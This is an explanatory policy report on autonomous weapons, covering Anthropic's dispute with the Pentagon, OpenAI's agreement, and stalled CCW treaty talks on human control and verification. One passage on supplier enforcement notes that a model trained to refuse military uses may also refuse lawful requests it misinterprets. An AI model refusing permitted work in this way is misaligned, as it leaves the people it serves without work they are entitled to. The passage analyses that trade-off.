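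The exceptions evidently still allowed a great deal of military work. Claude played a part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and American forces used it on the first day of the war against Iran, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer. The war began two days after Amodei's statement.

### The split rulings

The administration began switching to other companies' models, cancelled Anthropic's federal contracts and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Amodei had noted that the government had never applied this label to an American company. Anthropic challenged the decision in two parallel lawsuits.

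In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold another, made by the Pentagon under a different law. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's security argument that Anthropic could influence how its models behaved. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The ruling still stood in mid-November.

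The courts considered different legal grounds for the same punishment. A government may be genuinely worried about a supplier and also want to punish it for speaking out, so the rulings contradict each other less directly than they seem to. Neither ruling settles whether AI is reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

The appeals court's reason could apply to many companies besides Anthropic. Any company that trains and updates an AI model can influence how the model behaves, even if the company accepts every use the government wants. The question for the next supplier is whether this ability alone makes it a risk, or whether it must also have shown that it might use the ability.

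### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also listed limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, but worded them differently. The agreement let the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control.

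That condition is narrower than Anthropic's exception. The directive requires human judgment but not a person's approval of each target, so a weapon could satisfy it and still select its own targets. OpenAI said the contract tied the Pentagon to the policies in force when they signed it. That would matter if the department later weakened the directive, but those policies already allowed autonomous weapons.

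OpenAI also relied on a technical limit. It said its models would run only in data centres, and that fully autonomous weapons would need software on board. This is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its link, but less of one for a weapon with a good connection, which could receive a target from a distant computer. OpenAI would also keep control of its safety software and have staff with security clearances involved in the work.

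| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| General military use | Yes, with two exceptions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons with today's models | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control |
| Who can change the limit | The company, as models improve | The contract refers to existing law and policy |
| Other safeguards | Offered joint research on reliability | Data-centre use, the company's safety software and cleared staff |

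Trump's June memorandum may make both approaches harder. It requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Safety software that refuses some military requests could conflict with these rules, even if the supplier agreed to allow all lawful uses.

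Freedberg describes the order as a response to Anthropic, but he reports that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model, a use the exceptions would allow. Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told him that the memorandum probably came too late to affect the original lawsuits. If the government lost, officials could still start again under the new policy.

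### Should the government or the supplier decide?

There are good reasons for elected governments to decide what their armed forces may do. Voters can replace the president and Congress, but not the head of an AI company. If every supplier wrote its own rules for war, soldiers might have to use three programs that each define "autonomous weapon" differently. A company might also change its rules when it got a new owner.

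But that does not oblige a particular company to help. An engine maker can refuse to sell an engine for a helicopter if it thinks the engine will fail, and it may know more about the engine than the buyer does. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another contractor and offered to help it switch. The two sides were closer on this point than the argument suggested, but they disagreed about what else the government could do to a company that refused.

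The government's strongest reply is that some suppliers can't easily be replaced. If only one company makes a model good enough to defend a city, its refusal in effect sets a national policy that nobody voted for. But a refusal is mostly an inconvenience when several companies make similar models, and Trump's memorandum directs agencies to buy from several suppliers. The more agencies succeed in doing this, the weaker the government's case for punishing a supplier that refuses.

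An "any lawful use" term gives elected lawmakers less control than it may seem to, because much of what limits American autonomous weapons is in a directive that officials can waive or rewrite. A supplier that accepts the term is therefore relying heavily on officials' future choices. If Congress passed the Senate committee's rules, the term would provide more protection, and a company would have less reason to add limits of its own.

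How a supplier enforces its limits also matters. A contract can exclude a use before anyone depends on the software, but the company may not be able to check what happens on a classified network. Training the model to refuse works without the company monitoring its use, but the model may also refuse a lawful request that it misinterprets. Cutting off the service is the most certain method but also the most dangerous, because a ship's crew using the software to track incoming missiles could die over a contract dispute.

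A company that won't support a use should therefore say so before the sale, and the Pentagon should be able to test for any refusals built into the model. If the two later disagree, the software should keep doing the jobs they agreed on until the Pentagon has a replacement. The company could then decline new work but couldn't shut off the software during a battle.

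## Why have states not agreed on a treaty?

States have not agreed on a treaty mainly because they negotiate in a forum where any one of them can block a decision, and the United States and Russia oppose binding rules. In November 2026 the forum's members agreed to spend two more years writing an "instrument" without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Supporters of a treaty also disagree about how much human control to require, and nobody has a good way to check software for a hidden autonomous mode.

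The CCW is a framework treaty from 1980. Its 128 parties add rules by agreeing on protocols, each covering one kind of weapon, such as blinding lasers. There are five protocols, the newest from 2003. The parties decide by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

The parties first discussed autonomous weapons in 2014 and set up the group of government experts in 2016. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, but a review conference in 2021 failed to start treaty negotiations. In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without saying whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group met formally for 30 days over the next three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

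### What the experts agreed in September

The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, said on the day of adoption that he understood this wording to refer to what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for. In his understanding, a weapon falls outside the description if the people carrying out the attack have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, but not if they have given it only a category of target.

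The Pentagon makes a similar distinction, but whether it classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous depends partly on what the weapon's makers or users intend. It could therefore classify a drone as semi-autonomous because the crew never plans to switch on its search mode, even though the same drone would count as autonomous under the definition used in the Geneva talks.

Most of the proposed rules restate the law of war. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 would forbid the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It also called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed measures that states "should" take to ensure it:

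- A human assesses the legal obligations, with due regard for ethics.
- The weapon can't significantly change its own mission without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
- It operates within a defined perimeter and only against military objects.

Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) pointed out that this draft called for human control but did not prohibit weapons that inherently lack it. The chair had also removed an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July similar language was back, and the ICRC urged states to keep it.

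The Washington Post reported on 26 September that American and Russian delegates had repeatedly changed the draft text over about 15 hours of closed talks. According to InternetUA, a Ukrainian site that summarised the report, the final text no longer required that weapons work predictably and reliably or that users consider ethics. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many as other delegations, and smaller delegations couldn't keep up with the changes.

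NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) reports that the Post relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen. Austria's public remarks support the general picture. Its delegate complained at a preparatory meeting the following week of deleted paragraphs and of fundamental changes that a few delegations had made at the last minute, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

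IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also mentions the most striking reported deletion, a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had selected. This requirement may have been weaker than it sounds. The closest provision in the December draft called for a human to assess the legal obligations that arise from the weapon's selection and engagement of targets, which an officer could do before launch, and nothing in the draft required a person to approve each target.

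The group also replaced "context-appropriate human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment", but states that accepted the new wording did not agree on what it would oblige them to do. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Türkiye joined the consensus with a long list of reservations. It said that the phrase set no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

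### Three standards and one launch

Diplomats have spent years choosing between "meaningful human control", "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the American "appropriate levels of human judgment". Applying each standard to the same case makes the differences easier to see. Suppose a unit is about to send a drone over a valley for two hours to attack any tank of one model, with no radio link after launch.

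"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition, so whether a weapon is under such control depends on who is judging. The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, set out a strict version in which a person must select each target and be able to tell combatants from civilians without relying on the machine's assessment. Miller, the military lawyer, would accept control by a commander who understands the weapon, limits where and how long it operates, and investigates if it does something unexpected.

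| Standard | What it demands of this launch | Can the drone go? |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, strict version | A person selects each tank | No |
| Meaningful human control, Miller's version | The commander understands the drone and limits where and how long it searches | Yes, if she can predict well enough what it will hit |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control (December draft) | A human makes the legal assessment; the drone has limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks, and can disable itself | Probably, if the valley has little civilian traffic |
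| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Commander and operator can exercise whatever judgment the Pentagon considers appropriate | Yes, if officials have approved the drone for such missions |

The two versions of meaningful human control differ more from each other than Miller's version differs from the American standard. States would therefore settle little by replacing one phrase with another unless they also agreed on what an officer must know and do before a launch.

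Campaigners have been fairly flexible about the wording. *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), by the British campaign group Article 36, treated meaningful human control and an earlier CCW phrase as the same threshold. But the group wants a ban on any weapon that falls below that threshold. The December draft contained no such ban, and the American standard is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite.

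Like the American standard, "context-appropriate" is flexible enough to suit very different weapons, but it lets the state that launches the weapon decide what the context requires. A treaty could reduce that freedom by setting limits for particular contexts.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

By early September, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 CCW parties among them. A year earlier, Brazil had made the same offer on behalf of 42 countries, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the report a sufficient foundation even after the cuts.

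The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, was to make the next decision. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair its committee on autonomous weapons, had proposed negotiating a draft protocol by 2028, with 15 days of talks in each of the two years. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to move faster, with 25 days of talks and a draft protocol in 2027 (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*).

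On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a committee of the UN General Assembly for the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". Only the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against, and nine countries abstained. But an instrument can be a set of voluntary guidelines, so the vote overstates support for a treaty. During the review conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it, according to JURIST, a legal news service. That count is a better measure of support for a treaty, although states that are only "open" to negotiations have not promised much.

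*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on Monday and that by Thursday evening every operative part of Schialer's proposal was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, though nobody seemed to know what that was. Overnight it became a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

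At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a text to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. The experts will now work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide on its legal force after it is drafted.

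The Swiss foreign ministry called the compromise "a significant step forward" in a release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, who presided over the conference, also defended it, and the Swiss noted that the consensus rule had ruled out an immediate treaty mandate. But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, called it an "empty agreement" that would prolong discussions for years. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

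The Swiss have a point, because the previous mandate was only for elements of an instrument and this one is for the instrument itself. That is a small step after more than ten years of talks. The critics are right that two years may pass without a binding rule, but the word "negotiate" would not have prevented that, because Russia or the United States could have blocked a finished protocol in 2028 as easily as the mandate in 2026. The supporters lost a commitment to aim for a treaty, which would have made a later refusal more embarrassing.

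### What governments want

Treaty supporters argue that states wrote the law of war without automated targeting decisions in mind. Austria told the September meeting that common rules would prevent each country from interpreting the law in its own way, and that another mandate for discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Several states have already sponsored a draft sixth protocol, and one of them told the expert group that the draft overlapped with the chair's text on human control, weapons reviews and the prohibition of certain systems, according to a United Nations transcript.

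The United States prefers voluntary norms. It argued earlier that no fixed level of human judgment suits every weapon. That is true, but a treaty could set different levels for different weapons. The United States also has a military reason to avoid binding limits, since it is setting up a command to field more autonomous drones and expects enemies to jam the drones' links to their operators.

Russia says that existing law already applies in full and that it sees no convincing argument for further prohibitions. It told the September meeting that human control is important but that each state should decide how to exercise it. It also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm done in war. That may be true of a well-tested weapon used far from civilians, but the drones in Zaporizhzhia are evidence against letting Russia set its own limits. Russia calls the CCW the best forum and discussion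 elsewhere counterproductive. It can veto the CCW's decisions, which gives it a reason to prefer that forum.

China's position is less clear. In September it supported continuing to develop rules for emerging technologies within the CCW, and said it expected the review conference to agree by consensus on a mandate for the next step. In a 2022 working paper it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described by five features: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout, can't be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapons. For example, it would allow a drone that chose every target itself, as long as the drone obeyed a recall command.

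India has long argued that a binding treaty would be premature. It also argues that rules should neither stigmatise the technology nor widen the gap between countries that have it and those that don't. It voted against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but was not among the five opponents this October. Israel has told the expert group that existing law is adequate and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. Both countries face armed neighbours and have large weapons industries, so they would give up more under a treaty than most of its supporters would.

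Ukraine's support for a treaty depends largely on which rule the treaty contains. Its forces fight under constant jamming, so a requirement to keep every drone connected until impact would take away one of their most effective weapons, drones with terminal guidance. Ukraine could much more easily accept a requirement that a person choose each target. Terminal guidance already meets that requirement, and Ukraine's own rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack. Treaty supporters who want Ukraine and its neighbours on their side would do better to insist that a person choose each target than to insist that every drone stay connected.

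### A treaty made somewhere else

States that want a treaty can write one without Russia's consent by negotiating outside the CCW, as they have done twice before. In 1996 the CCW's parties agreed only to tighten their limits on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a full ban on anti-personnel mines, which they signed in December 1997. After a CCW conference in 2006 failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, Norway invited willing governments to negotiate a ban, and that treaty was ready by 2008.

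Most of the world's states have joined each of the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. The treaties still affected some countries that stayed out, because buyers disappeared and the weapons became an embarrassment. But this did not stop the United States from sending Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023 and approving anti-personnel mines for it in 2024. Five countries that border Russia (Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) have since left the mine treaty because they feared an invasion.

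Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatise than landmines were. Campaigners against mines could show a mine and the child who had stepped on it. But a person killed by an autonomous drone has the same injuries as one killed by a piloted drone, and investigators may need weeks to learn which kind it was. Armies also expect more from autonomy than they did from mines, so they would be slower to give it up.

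An outside treaty could still be useful. Its members could refuse to export targeting software and components or to host an ally's prohibited weapons. They could also agree on detailed rules without Russia's approval. However, the countries most likely to use these weapons would not help write the rules or be bound by them.

The UN General Assembly offers a route between the two. It decides by majority vote, so it could convene negotiations that every member may join and none can block. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a conference that worked by consensus. The treaty's supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it within a week. But the Assembly can't make a country join, and the United States signed the arms trade treaty without ratifying it.

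Governments can also make political declarations, which are quick to write but easy to abandon. In 2023 the United States launched one on the responsible military use of AI, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Declarations would be more useful if they set specific limits, such as a maximum time that a drone may search for a target.

### The agreement on nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one narrow point, that the decision to use nuclear weapons needs to stay under human control. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this at a meeting in Peru in November 2024. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar joint commitment in 2022.

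Neither the United States nor China appears to have withdrawn the 2024 statement, so it probably still stands as a declaration of policy. But it was never a treaty, it provides for no inspections, and Biden left office two months later. It also doesn't cover software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. A president who had six minutes to react to a computer's warning would comply with the statement while relying almost entirely on the computer.

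The two governments could agree on this because neither had to give anything up. Neither wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and a nuclear launch is rare enough for a person to approve each one. Conventional weapons are different because armies fire them thousands of times a day and see a military advantage in letting some of them act alone. The statement is therefore a weak precedent for a rule about drones, though it shows that rivals can agree on human control of a particular decision.

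### Could anyone check?

Inspectors can count missiles, but they may not be able to tell by looking at a drone whether it chooses its own targets or waits for its pilot to choose. Gubrud and Altmann warned in 2013 that changing one kind into the other could be as simple as flipping a software switch. They thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon has no autonomous mode, and expected states to reject the attempt as too intrusive. Even if inspectors read all of a weapon's code, a later update could add such a mode.

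One proposal is to check individual attacks afterwards. When an operator selects a target and gives the command to fire, the control console would save what the operator saw and did. A sealed recorder, whose design everyone could examine, would calculate a short code called a hash from that record and stamp it with the time. The state would keep the record, and an international body would collect only the hashes, which reveal nothing about the operation. If investigators later suspected that a weapon had acted alone, they could ask for the record and check it against the stored hash, which would not match if even one bit of the record had been changed.

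A second recorder on the weapon would log when the weapon fired. If the console sent a command before the shot and the command's code reached the weapon, investigators would have evidence that a person gave the order.

The scheme would work best for a large drone that returns to base. No inspectorate could register and visit all the cheap drones that Ukraine builds, many of which destroy themselves when they explode. Jamming could also stop the code from reaching the weapon. A sealed record would not prove that the operator had thought about the target, because an officer who approved a name after 20 seconds would leave just as valid a hash as one who had studied it for an hour.

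States do keep some agreements that nobody verifies. Gubrud and Altmann cite the bans on blinding lasers and expanding bullets. Armies had little reason to cheat on those bans because other weapons could do much the same job. They would have more reason to cheat on a ban on autonomous weapons, since a drone that keeps working under jamming could decide a battle. Gubrud and Altmann also point out that a powerful autonomous weapon needs large-scale testing, which is hard to hide. That is more reassuring about swarms built to attack warships than about a $100 module on a small quadcopter.

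Hardware sometimes reveals what a drone's software does, as the missing antennas did in Zaporizhzhia, so negotiators could write some limits in physical terms. Inspectors can't easily confirm that software stops a drone searching after 12 minutes, but they can measure its battery and calculate how long it can fly. However, a battery limit would also ground piloted drones, which need the same endurance to reach their targets.
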